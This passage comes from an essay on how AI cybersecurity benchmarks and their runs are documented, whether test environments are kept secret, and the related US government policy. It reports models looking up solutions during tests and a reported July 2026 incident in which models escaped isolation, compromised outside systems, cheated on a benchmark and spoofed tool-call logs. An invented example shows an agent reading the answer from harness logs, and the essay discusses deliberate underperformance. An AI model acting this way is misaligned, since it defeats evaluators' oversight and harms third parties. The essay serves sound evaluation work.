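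The card's caveats become a list of known defects and unintended solutions, which will grow after the benchmark's release. When NIST checked Cybench transcripts, it found three instances of GPT-5 looking up a solution online, one of o3 doing so, and none for nine other models. If the card noted that solutions are online, the next tester would know to block internet access or check every success. NIST also advises benchmark designers to standardise what agents may do on each benchmark, which makes cheating easier to recognise and scores easier to compare.

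Training data is the least natural match, since a benchmark has none. The closest equivalent is the trial stage, when builders may drop tasks that an existing model solves, so the card should name the models used in the trials.

### What system cards add

Release decisions usually rest on more than one test, and a card for a single benchmark cannot show how the tests fit together. Whoever publishes results for a suite should therefore list its parts, their overlaps and the rule that turns the results into a conclusion. The simplest rule is an average, but it can hide important differences. A model that scores 90% on capture-the-flag tasks, 60% on exploit writing and 0% on a cyber range averages 50%. So does a model that scores 50% on all three, but only the second model can carry an attack through a network. Another rule is to treat a model as dangerous if it crosses a threshold on any test.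 If a harmless model has a 5% chance of crossing each of six thresholds by luck, and the tests are independent, this rule raises a false alarm about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). Overlaps can also skew the conclusion. CAIBench contains most of Cybench, so a suite that includes both gives the shared tasks extra weight.

Some system cards also have revision histories, such as the change log in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. Benchmarks need these more than models do, because builders repair benchmarks without renaming them. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang's *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes how the benchmark's infrastructure was upgraded and its tasks revised to stop agents from succeeding through shortcuts. A score on version 1 may include successes that version 2 would prevent, and a reader who sees only the name "CVE-Bench" can't tell which version was used.

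A third item to borrow is a list of incidents. A security benchmark gives a capable system hacking tools and a reason to use them, so the test itself can do damage. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) recounts OpenAI's report that in July 2026 its models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of other organisations' systems. With an incident list, the next tester can see how a system has escaped from a given environment, and readers can see which results came from runs in which a system escaped.

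Finally, a system card connects test results to a decision. The most developed proposal for this is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. It asks developers to state which scores would be strong evidence that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those thresholds before the test. In one of its sample answers, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, while a higher score only means that more testing is needed. Developers should also report what evidence would overturn their conclusion, how much time they had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant. Cyber sections of system cards would benefit from the same disclosures, because readers can't tell from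 a score of 54% on some set of tasks whether the developer found the result alarming.

### The existing formats

Researchers have proposed several standard formats, which differ mainly in what they document. The card in *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) describes a single benchmark in 30 fields, covering its purpose, data, methodology, targeted risks, and ethical and legal matters. The fields include out-of-scope uses, a guide to interpreting scores, and reference results. Sokol and colleagues interviewed potential users about the format. They also drafted cards automatically from papers and asked the benchmarks' authors to correct them. Their worked examples are a test of social bias in question answering and a test of toxic text. Benchmarks of that kind are files of prompts, so the template understandably has no field for an environment. It also has no field for a version,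 an omission that matters more as a benchmark ages.

Eval Factsheets, by Bordes and colleagues, is a questionnaire for documenting an evaluation method rather than a dataset. Its 27 questions fall under five headings: context (who made the evaluation and when), scope (what it measures), structure (its data), method (how it works) and alignment (how reliable and valid it is). A completed factsheet would record the type of judge, the steps of the test, the model access a tester needs, and known limitations. Of the paper's three completed examples, the closest to a security test is HumanEval, a coding benchmark that runs the model's code against unit tests. Its factsheet includes a warning that the tests are public but omits the software versions on the machine that runs the code. Those versions can determine whether an exploit works, although they hardly matter for short Python functions.

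EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues, proposes a card that documents a model. Each card lists the model's capability and safety results with the benchmark, metric and prompting method for each, and links to a BenchmarkCard where one exists. The card also has space for outside risk assessments. Dhar and colleagues want developers to publish a procedure for disputing a claim, with a responsible team and deadlines for replies. The prompting columns are of limited use for a cyber range, where the network and the tools matter far more than the number of examples in the prompt. Details of the network and tools would have to go in the footnotes.

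The sample cards also show that blank fields are ambiguous. In the card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, the whole safety section reads "N.A". A reader can't tell whether Alibaba ran no safety tests, ran some without publishing them, or thought them irrelevant to a base model. Security cards need separate words for "none", "unknown" and "withheld". Otherwise, a reader could mistake a range with unknown defenders, which could be of any difficulty, for one with no defenders, which is easier than most.

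STREAM covers how a developer describes a single evaluation in a model report. It has 28 criteria in six groups: threat relevance, test construction and scoring, model elicitation (how testers got the best performance out of the model), model performance, baseline performance, and interpretation. A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. McCaslin and colleagues developed the criteria with 23 outside experts and had five people grade two real reports to see whether the graders reached similar scores. Developers may leave out sensitive details without losing credit if they give them to an independent body, which then provides a statement for the report.

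McCaslin and colleagues thought it would be relatively straightforward to extend STREAM to cybersecurity, but no cyber version seems to have appeared. When Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three developers' reports that October, it still covered only chemical and biological tests. Much of STREAM would carry over easily, including the criteria on thresholds, safeguards, human baselines and uncertainty. The section on test construction would need more work. It covers question formats, answer keys and graders, which suits a written exam, but none of the 28 criteria covers what the system could access or what defenses it faced.

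Evaluation Cards are the most ambitious of the formats, and their name is the easiest to confuse with the others. Reuel and colleagues sorted recommendations from 52 papers into five reporting categories that follow the life of an evaluation: design, before execution, execution, lifecycle, and reporting and publication. They then built software that fills in as much of each card as it can from existing sources. It takes benchmark details from automatically generated BenchmarkCards, run details from a shared repository called Every Eval Ever, and model details from public catalogues.

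Each score in an Evaluation Card has a path with five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. Reuel and colleagues give the example of the statement that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests. The path for this score consists of the MATH family, a composite published by the company Artificial Analysis, the MATH-500 benchmark, a split of advanced problems, and accuracy as the metric. Such a path would separate the two ExploitBench scores of 100% and 54%, because best-of-five success and success per run are different metrics. The path has no level for the environment, but a builder could register the defended and undefended versions of a range as two splits.

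The software also attaches four signals to the records, showing whether the settings needed for a rerun are present, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores differ between setups or sources. For tests of agents, the first signal also covers the harness, an evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Reuel and colleagues deliberately assign no grades. The last signal is crude because it uses a fixed threshold of five percentage points and ignores sampling error, so on small security benchmarks it would mostly detect chance differences. For example, if a system has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks, two runs will differ by more than five points about 58% of the time.

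NIST has not yet filled the gap. Its draft templates cover datasets and models, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*, and the comment period ran until 16 September 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another draft, AI 200-2, which offers organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments instead of one-size-fits-all tests. If every organisation builds its own suite, fewer scores will be directly comparable, and readers will depend even more on how each suite is described. ISED refers to an evaluation report template from CAISI and expects more evaluators to use such templates, but warns that overly rigid ones could encourage gaming or hold back innovation.

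### Describing the harness

None of these five formats describes a harness in any depth. Gertler and colleagues propose a specification that does, with eight components: planning, memory, tools, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, checks and logs, and the runtime that handles retries and time limits. Its mandatory fields cover these components, the harness version and the model it runs, and individual disciplines can add their own extensions.

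Separating sandboxing from permissions is especially useful for security tests. A sandbox technically limits what an agent can reach, while permissions determine which actions it may take inside the sandbox without asking. Either can fail while the other holds. An agent may stay inside its sandbox but delete files it had no authority to touch, or it may break out of the sandbox, after which no approval rule can contain it. If a report mentions only a "secure environment", readers can't tell which of these protections was in place.

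Gertler and colleagues also distinguish a release from a run, because some agents can edit their own tools and instructions while they work. They want a record of the harness as released, the parts that may change, the configuration at the start, every material change, and the state at the end. Older proposals they discuss cover parts of this. HarnessCard describes a harness once, at publication, and "rollout cards" preserve the records of individual runs. Their new specification draws mostly on experience with coding agents, and they treat its use elsewhere as a hypothesis. It also excludes the target environment by definition, so it can't replace a benchmark card.

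| Format | Subject | Most useful fields for security tests | Main gaps for a cyber range |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchmarkCards | One benchmark | Out-of-scope uses, limitations, reference results | Version, environment, attempt budget |
| Eval Factsheets | One evaluation method | Judge, protocol, robustness checks | Machines, network, defenders, resets |
| EvalCards | One model | Outside risk assessments, links to benchmark cards | Environment, harness, attempt budget |
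| STREAM | One evaluation in a model report | Threat, safeguards, human baseline, interpretation | Network, defenders, resets |
| Evaluation Cards | One result, with its benchmark and model | Harness, run limits, relationship between evaluator and developer | Defenders, credentials, resets |
| Harness specification | One pairing of model and harness | Tools, sandbox, permissions, changes during a run | Everything about the target |

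### A benchmark card and a run report

The formats divide the facts differently, but a security test needs at least two documents. The benchmark's builders write a benchmark card, which stays the same whichever model is tested. The tester writes a run report for each evaluation. If ten companies test their models on one range, there should be one card and ten reports. If someone then finds a leftover file that contains the flag, the builders only have to correct one card. If each company had written its own description of the range, all ten would need correcting, and some would probably stay wrong.

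A version number links the two documents, so it has to change whenever the benchmark changes in a way that could affect a score. The conflicting task counts for ExploitGym show what happens otherwise. It helps to give the environment and the scoring rule separate version numbers. If only the scoring rule has changed, a tester can update old scores by applying the new rule to old transcripts. A change to the environment means running the models again, because the old transcripts describe attacks on a different target.

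Under STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues instead count information only if it is in the model report itself, even if the benchmark's original paper already contains it. They want readers to have all the evidence in one place and worry that important details get lost between documents. This is a fair concern, since links break and few people follow them, but a copy does not change when the original does. A benchmark card is compatible with STREAM's rule if software copies the card's main fields into each run report, with the version number and the date of copying.

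Gertler and colleagues recommend generating descriptions from the configuration wherever possible, because separately maintained documents soon go out of date. For cyber tests, the AI Security Institute's *Inspect Cyber*, a tool for building and running agentic cyber evaluations in a standard way, would be a natural place to do this. The institute released it because teams kept rewriting the same setup code for each new benchmark. Since the tool already sets up the machines and the network, it could export a description of them with little extra work.

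### A worked example

Ferrymoor is an invented cyber range that simulates a haulage company with six machines. In its payroll task, the AI system starts with an ordinary employee's account and has to read a secret string on the payroll server. The builders' benchmark card might look like this. A dagger marks items that none of the five general formats seems to provide as a separate field.

| Field | Entry |
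|---|---|
| Name and version | Ferrymoor payroll task; environment 1.2, scoring rule 2; October 2026 |
| Builder | A university laboratory; no funding from AI developers |
| A success supports | The claim that a system can get from one employee account to a protected server in a small, lightly defended network |
| A success does not support | Claims about breaking in from the internet or evading professional defenders |
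| Source and dates | New task, written in March 2026; no public solution known |
| Machines | Six virtual machines; exact images identified by checksum |
| Network boundary † | No route to the internet; a start-up check tries three outside addresses and stops the run if any of them answers |
| Credentials † | One employee account; no administrator passwords, source code or hints |
| Defenders † | Accounts lock after five wrong passwords; a monitor disconnects a machine after two serious alerts; no human defender |
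| Reset policy † | All six machines return to their original images before each attempt; parallel attempts share nothing |
| Scoring rule | Success is the correct string within three submissions; three checkpoints, reported separately |
| Rule on cheating † | Any route through the company's network counts; reading the string from the harness or the range's control software does not |
| Proof of solvability | A script solves the task in 11 minutes on environment 1.2 |
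| Human baseline | Four of five professional testers succeeded within eight hours |
| Known defects | The monitor cannot inspect encrypted traffic between the file server and the payroll server |
| Version history | Environment 1.1 removed a stray copy of the payroll file; 1.2 closed the control page described below; scoring rule 2 added the rule on cheating |
| Incidents | September 2026: a system reached the range's control page and restarted a machine |
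| Withheld | The solution script, which vetted testers can request |

A reader with some security experience could use this card to judge how closely Ferrymoor resembles a real company's network without seeing the builders' code.

The run report begins with the version number and then records what happened, including anything that differed from the card.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Ferrymoor payroll task; environment 1.2, scoring rule 2; checksums match |
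| Evaluator | An outside firm; the model's developer paid for the test |
| System | Model name and exact version; high reasoning effort; safeguards off |
| Harness | Name and version; command line and notes file; agent cannot edit its own tools |
| Attempt budget | Ten attempts; 200 turns or four hours each, whichever comes first |
| Network boundary as observed † | Start-up check passed every time; the firewall blocked 14 requests to outside addresses |
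| Credentials as supplied † | As on the card |
| Defenders as observed † | The monitor crashed in attempt 7; the tester discarded and replaced the attempt under a rule written before the run |
| Resets as observed † | Image checksums correct before all 11 attempts |
| Cheating audit † | A language model screened all 11 transcripts; two people read the six with a correct string and rejected attempt 9, in which the system had read the string from a harness log |
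| Result | Four successes in ten valid attempts; checkpoints reached in ten, eight and five |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 17% to 69% for this system on this task |
| Result by attempt | Successes in attempts 2, 4, 5 and 11; full transcripts kept |
| Decision | The developer limited the model's security features to vetted customers; it had set the threshold at three successes before the run |

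Without the cheating audit, the firm would have reported five successes instead of four. The discarded attempt would also have been a success, and readers who disagree with the firm's rule can use the information in the report to count it. They can also see that the decision was fairly close, because if the system's true success rate on this task is 40%, ten new attempts would produce fewer than three successes about one time in six.

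Suppose another laboratory tests a different model on the same version and reports eight successes in ten, with the monitor set to record attacks but not to stop them. A reader can see this difference by comparing the two cards' rows on defenders, without either laboratory releasing the range. The cards do not show how much the monitor affected the results, so the reader learns that the gap is unreliable but not how large it would be under equal conditions. Measuring that requires running both models with the same monitor settings.

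The run report repeats several fields from the benchmark card because builders can be wrong about their own environment. The builders of the capture-the-flag environment in Anthropic's disclosure would presumably have described it as offline on a card, and a firewall log would have shown that it was not.

The tester also needs records that the tested system cannot alter. Gertler and colleagues report that an independent investigation after OpenAI's July 2026 incident found that agents under evaluation had shared techniques for spoofing tool calls, so that the recorded commands differed from the ones that ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some spoofing, all of it small in scale. A cheating audit that relies only on the harness's transcripts could miss this, so it is safer to compare them with logs from the firewall and the target machines.

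A complete card can still mislead if the tester chooses what to put in it after seeing the results. Carro, Burnell and colleagues object in *PREP-Eval* that factsheets "can just wash questionable practices a posteriori". A company might run five benchmarks, publish a complete card for each of the two that came out well, and not mention the other three. They propose pre-registration, in which evaluators write down their goals, design and plan before the test and later explain any departures. In the Ferrymoor report, the rule for discarding attempts and the threshold for the decision are convincing only because the evaluator and developer set them beforehand. A dated public plan would let readers confirm that.

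### Too many formats

One objection to these standards is that they are fragmented too, although they were meant to fix fragmented reporting. Between August 2025 and June 2026, different groups published STREAM, EvalCards, Eval Factsheets and Evaluation Cards. The last three names are easy to confuse, and Bordes and colleagues' completed factsheets carry the heading "Evaluation card". A benchmark builder who wanted to follow all four would have to describe the same scoring rule several times in slightly different words.

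Reuel and colleagues agree that "coordination problems are not solved by adding another standard in isolation", and they see Evaluation Cards as a layer that joins existing formats. Their software accepts BenchmarkCards unchanged, converts run records from several common testing tools, and can treat "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as labels for the same model. Evaluators do not have to fill in another long form, and the software shows partly completed records with their gaps marked.

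Extraction by software works well for facts that someone has already written down, but many of the important facts about a cyber range are not in any public document. Software can't extract a reset policy from a paper that never mentions one, and it can flag the policy as missing only if its list of fields includes resets. Someone therefore has to add the security fields. Extending an existing format takes the least work, because a separate security format would have to repeat everything else. Bordes and colleagues allow for additions specific to a discipline, and Gertler and colleagues' "domain profiles" serve the same purpose. A security extension would add five fields to a benchmark card (network boundary, defenders, credentials, reset policy and cheating audit) and their observed values to a run report.

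The formats also compete less than their number suggests, because most of them document different things. An EvalCard for a model can link to a BenchmarkCard for each test, and a harness specification can supply the part of a run report that both leave out. For this to work, the formats need a shared way of identifying a benchmark, its version and a run, but their layouts don't have to match. If one document calls the range "Ferrymoor 1.2" and another calls it "Ferrymoor (autumn release)", neither a reader nor a program can be sure that both describe the same test, even if every other field is filled in carefully.

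## The case for keeping test environments closed

Some test builders want to describe their tests on a standard card without releasing them. They worry that some tests contain material that would help attackers. They also argue that a security test measures ability only while its tasks are new to the system taking it, so publishing the tasks ruins the test. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the AI security firm Armadin, says the firm had concluded by the last quarter of 2025 that public cybersecurity benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin sells its own AI hacking agents, so Slater has a commercial interest in this claim, but other evidence also suggests that models outgrow public tests quickly.

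The case for closed environments combines separate arguments about contamination, misuse and tuning. Each of them justifies withholding different parts of a test.

### Contamination

Suppose a model read the solutions to a quarter of a benchmark's tasks during training and can solve 40% of the rest unaided. It scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 55%. An equally able model that has not read the solutions scores 40%. The scores alone don't show whether the 15-point gap comes from skill or from training data. Looking up solutions online during the test inflates a system's score in the same way.

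Contamination is a good reason to withhold the answers, and usually the tasks as well, because anyone who has a task can solve it and post the solution. The argument is weaker for machine images, because a builder can release an image that creates a new flag at every start. A memorised flag is then useless, although a memorised method of attack would still work. Contamination gives no reason to hide the scoring rule, the network conditions, the attempt budget or the score at which a developer would call a model dangerous, because reading these does not make a model better at breaking into a server.

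Secrecy also gives little protection to tasks that come from real software. Anthropic notes that ExploitGym uses vulnerabilities that maintainers have already patched. The patches are public, and the bug reports and researchers' explanations often are too, so a model can learn the answer without seeing the benchmark. Testers can get better protection by using only recent vulnerabilities, as OpenAI did in its second version of ExploitBench. Secrecy is more useful for invented tasks, such as an attack on a fictional company, because only the builders have the answer.

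### Misuse

An exploit benchmark describes software flaws and includes working attacks as its reference solutions. An attack is more dangerous if the flaw is unpatched, because it works against everyone who uses the software, not only those who have not installed an update. Some tests produce such attacks. Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test, for example, has models attack fully patched open-source projects, so a success probably reveals a flaw that nobody has fixed. Publishing the list of projects is not hazardous, but publishing the transcript of a success is hazardous until the maintainers fix the flaw.

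An environment with automatic scoring can also be used to train an AI system by trial and error. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a benchmark of five web applications with 118 known vulnerabilities. Its developers plan to release the benchmark and propose using the applications to generate training data for security agents. A criminal group could use them the same way. It is hard to know how much a public benchmark would help such a group, because it could also download and practise on old versions of real software.

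The misuse argument supports withholding working exploits, tasks with unpatched flaws, transcripts of successful attacks and images that copy a real organisation's network. It hardly applies to an invented office network with textbook weaknesses, and it does not justify hiding the test conditions. A criminal might use scores to find the model that is best at hacking, but developers already publish this information in their system cards. Much of the risk also fades with time, so builders can publish a task once the maintainers have fixed the flaw and users have had reasonable time to update.

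### Tuning to a known test

Tuning means adjusting a model or its harness to do well on a particular test, and it doesn't require leaked answers. A developer can train a model on similar tasks, write prompts that suit the benchmark's format, or keep whichever version of the model scores best. Slater told Axios that Armadin's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and human expertise.

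Some of that gain was probably real skill, and a fresh test can show how much. Suppose training raises a model's score on a known test from 40% to 80%, but only from 40% to 50% on an unseen test of the same kind and difficulty. About 10 points carry over to new tasks, and the other 30 are specific to the known test. This comparison requires tasks that the developer has not seen.

A developer may also want to lower its model's score. If a high score leads to a government review, the developer could train the model to fail just enough tasks to avoid one. Keeping the threshold secret makes this harder, but keeping the tasks secret helps more, because a developer that knows the threshold is 50% but doesn't know the tasks can't reliably aim for 49%.

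The risk that developers will tune their systems to a benchmark is a better reason to withhold environment images than contamination is, because a developer with an exact copy of the environment can practise in it even without the answers. The same risk can justify hiding part of the scoring. In a software-repair test by the benchmarking company Vals AI, a patch passes if the code compiles, the original attack no longer causes an error, and some hidden checks give the same result as they do for the maintainers' fix. The rule is public, but because those checks are hidden, a model can't rely on a patch that blocks only the one attack it has seen.

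### Saturation

According to Axios, Stanford's 2026 AI Index warns that models now reach top scores within months on tests designed to stay hard for years. Cybersecurity benchmarks fit this description. On Cybench, which dates from 2024, *Section 3* reports scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, so Mythos Preview could not score higher than its predecessor. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about the strongest models. CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 tasks, but in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI judged in June that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated it too. According to *CyberCertBench* (2026), multiple-choice tests of security knowledge often have the same problem.

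Lee and Brumley (2026) introduced ExploitBench in May. The eight publicly available models they tested could routinely crash the V8 engine but could not reliably run their own code on it. About four months later, in September, OpenAI reported a score of 100% on the benchmark, counting the best of five attempts.

Saturation and contamination are different problems, however. On a saturated test, the best models score too close to the maximum, and to each other, for the test to rank them, and they may have done so by mastering the tasks. A contaminated test overstates a model's ability, but the score can be far from the maximum, like the 55% in the example above. Hiding the tasks can reduce contamination, but models can still become good at hidden tasks, so a saturated test needs harder tasks, whether or not those are secret.

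*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence on whether secrecy delays saturation. It covers 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them unrelated to security. The researchers measured saturation as exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by its standard error. This index is 1 when the scores are identical and close to 0 when the gap is several times the error. On this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Saturation did not differ meaningfully between public and private tests, and the researchers concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent it.

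This conclusion is plausible, but the comparison behind it is weak because only four of the benchmarks were private. Four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all fall outside the 29 about 6% of the time. So even if all four private benchmarks had fallen outside the 29, that simple count would not have been convincing evidence that secrecy helps.

The figure of 29 also depends on how the researchers estimated the error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test of *n* items as if it had only √*n*, which makes the error larger and the test look more saturated. Under this rule, the three best Cybench scores above (100%, 100% and 96%, on 35 tasks) give an index of 0.78, which counts as high. With the full number of tasks, the index is 0.23, which counts as low. Akhtar and colleagues report that fewer than a fifth of their benchmarks stay in the same band when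 they use the full number of items. The ranking from most to least saturated hardly changes, so their finding that larger tests tend to be less saturated is more reliable than the figure of 29.

Some cyber tests that outsiders can't easily obtain have taken longer to saturate, but probably because they are harder. Irregular developed CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, and does not appear to have released it. Epoch AI lists scores on it of 0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5. But Epoch AI also counted two public tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, as unsaturated at the time.

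Purpose-built ranges also become easier as models improve. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released over eighteen months, on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose steadily with each multiplication of the computing power spent on a run, with no observed plateau. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete both ranges. It finished the industrial one in only three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI, so that range could still separate strong models from weaker ones.

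### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data. Data providers submit a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access, and learn how well leading models do on their task. Model providers submit models and learn how these compare with others on the same data and metrics. According to NIST's *FAQs*, anyone who accepts the programme's rules and participation agreement can take part. NIST protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret.

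The three opening tests all use images, and none concerns security. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists them with their test plans, the number of trials and the metric:

| Test | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Reading measurements from quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking images of variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

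NIST also publishes the results. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises a leaderboard that lists the dataset, task, model name, metric, score and uncertainty for each eligible model. The site also names the organisations that submit models, and NIST plans to update its summary reports at least once a year. The programme is still small and launched with results from a single example model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests, but gives no dates for them. It warns that results on so few datasets may not carry over to new ones.

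AITE is good evidence that a test can keep its data secret and still publish a test plan, a metric and error estimates. Applying the same approach to a cyber range would take more work than applying it to an image test, which needs only a picture and a correct answer, because NIST would have to run a whole network for each attack and describe the network's defenders, accounts and resets.

### Executive Order 14409

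The US government has chosen much greater secrecy for its own cyber benchmark. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in full in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

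The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", who receive it early to strengthen their defences. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence, but developers can't opt out of the designation. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

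On 3 August a White House official said that the framework for evaluating AI models had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it. The framework is not classified, but the official said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials went through it with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, but companies that were not invited could not read it.

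Citing unnamed sources, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either criterion. On 27 August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said the agency wanted access to "all the models" but did not name any participating company. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still did not know.

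| Item | Public status |
|---|---|
| Who sets the benchmark and who designates models | Published in the order on 2 June |
| Benchmark tasks and environments | Classified |
| Threshold for a covered model | Classified, according to Axios |
| Voluntary framework | Unclassified; still unpublished in mid-October |
| Names of covered models and trusted partners | Not announced in August |

The order does not explain why the benchmark has to be classified. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests that the secrecy may be partly unavoidable. The NSA may want to test models on unpatched flaws or on copies of government networks, and the misuse argument would justify keeping both secret. Hiding the threshold is harder to justify, because developers can't aim for it precisely without the tasks.

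None of the three arguments supports withholding the framework, which by all accounts consists of procedures and definitions. Much of the harm from withholding it falls on smaller laboratories. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds, the covered models or the list of trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a compromise in which the benchmark stays classified but developers can use a public measure of computing power or capability to tell whether to expect a review.

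The government may be withholding results as well. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), dated 26 June, Senator Ted Budd responded to reports that officials had told CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked the administration to let the centre publish as much as possible, and pointed out that the centre's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned businesses about security weaknesses in its models. Evaluators can usually publish findings like these without releasing the tasks behind them.

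### The limits of secrecy

A secret test is useful only while its tasks stay unseen, and each use puts that at risk. Testing a model on its developer's servers reveals the tasks to the developer. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the tasks or training on them, but outsiders can't easily check that it complies. If each model tested carried a 2% chance of a leak, a benchmark would have about an even chance of staying secret through 35 models. The tested system may also try to obtain the answers itself. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the models were trying to cheat on the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

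Secrecy also hides defects. Because CyberGym's tasks were public, Epoch AI could check them and found that about 5% describe the vulnerability too vaguely to identify it. It therefore treated 95% as the highest achievable score. When the security company XBOW published scores for six models on an internal benchmark of web attacks, Epoch AI could not confirm any further details of the test. Epoch AI also had to ask Irregular whether the CyScenarioBench scores from different laboratories were comparable. Publishing the benchmark's name and version number with every score would have made that question easier to answer without disclosing anything about the tasks.

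Public release does not reveal every defect either. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI privately that only an estimated 60% to 70% of its vulnerabilities allow a full attack under the default settings. A raw score of 60% could therefore be close to the maximum achievable, though few readers would guess this.

An undetected defect matters more in the classified benchmark because a designation depends on the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes independent assessors with security clearance. If a task were broken, the NSA might underestimate every model it tested, and the developers would have no way to tell.

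A developer can also have access to the closed test that measures its own models. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test and OpenAI's 15 internal cyber ranges are closed to rivals, but each company can use its own test throughout development. This can inflate a score even if nobody trains on the tasks. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with a 50% chance of solving each of 40 private tasks. The highest of the ten scores will be about 62% on average, purely by luck, so a developer that releases that version and reports that score will overstate the model's ability by about 12 points. Running the chosen version again would remove this bias, and so would having someone else test it on tasks the developer has never used.

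Builders can also keep only some of the tasks secret. Akhtar and colleagues recommend periodic updates and hidden subsets that change over time. A builder could keep the current tasks closed and publish the retired ones, so that outsiders can look for faults in the design. This is harder for small benchmarks. If the builder of a 40-task test hides half of the tasks and bases the score on those alone, the standard error at a score of 50% rises from 8 to 11 percentage points. To restore the original precision, the builder would have to write 20 more secret tasks, then replace tasks as they leak or become too easy.

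## The case against making documentation compulsory

Someone can believe that every security benchmark should have a good documentation card and still oppose requiring one. A requirement helps only if it leads people who would otherwise publish no details to publish accurate ones. It also creates work for people who already publish accurate details, and some may stop building benchmarks as a result.

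A rule may also be unnecessary, at least in theory. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that sellers who can prove good news about a product have a reason to reveal it, so buyers can treat silence as a sign of bad news. Suppose three companies report the same score on a hacking benchmark after allowing one, five and 100 attempts per task. The company that allowed one attempt gains by saying so. Readers then assume that the silent companies allowed more, which gives the company that allowed five a reason to disclose it too. Only the company that allowed 100 stays silent, and readers can infer that it allowed more attempts than the others.

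This argument assumes that readers notice what is missing and that nobody has an innocent reason to leave it out. Both assumptions are doubtful for security benchmarks. Few readers would think to ask whether the tester reset the machines between attempts, and a developer may be withholding details that would help attackers. A rule could address much of this by requiring developers to fill in every field with either a value, "unknown" or "withheld", which is far less demanding than requiring full publication.

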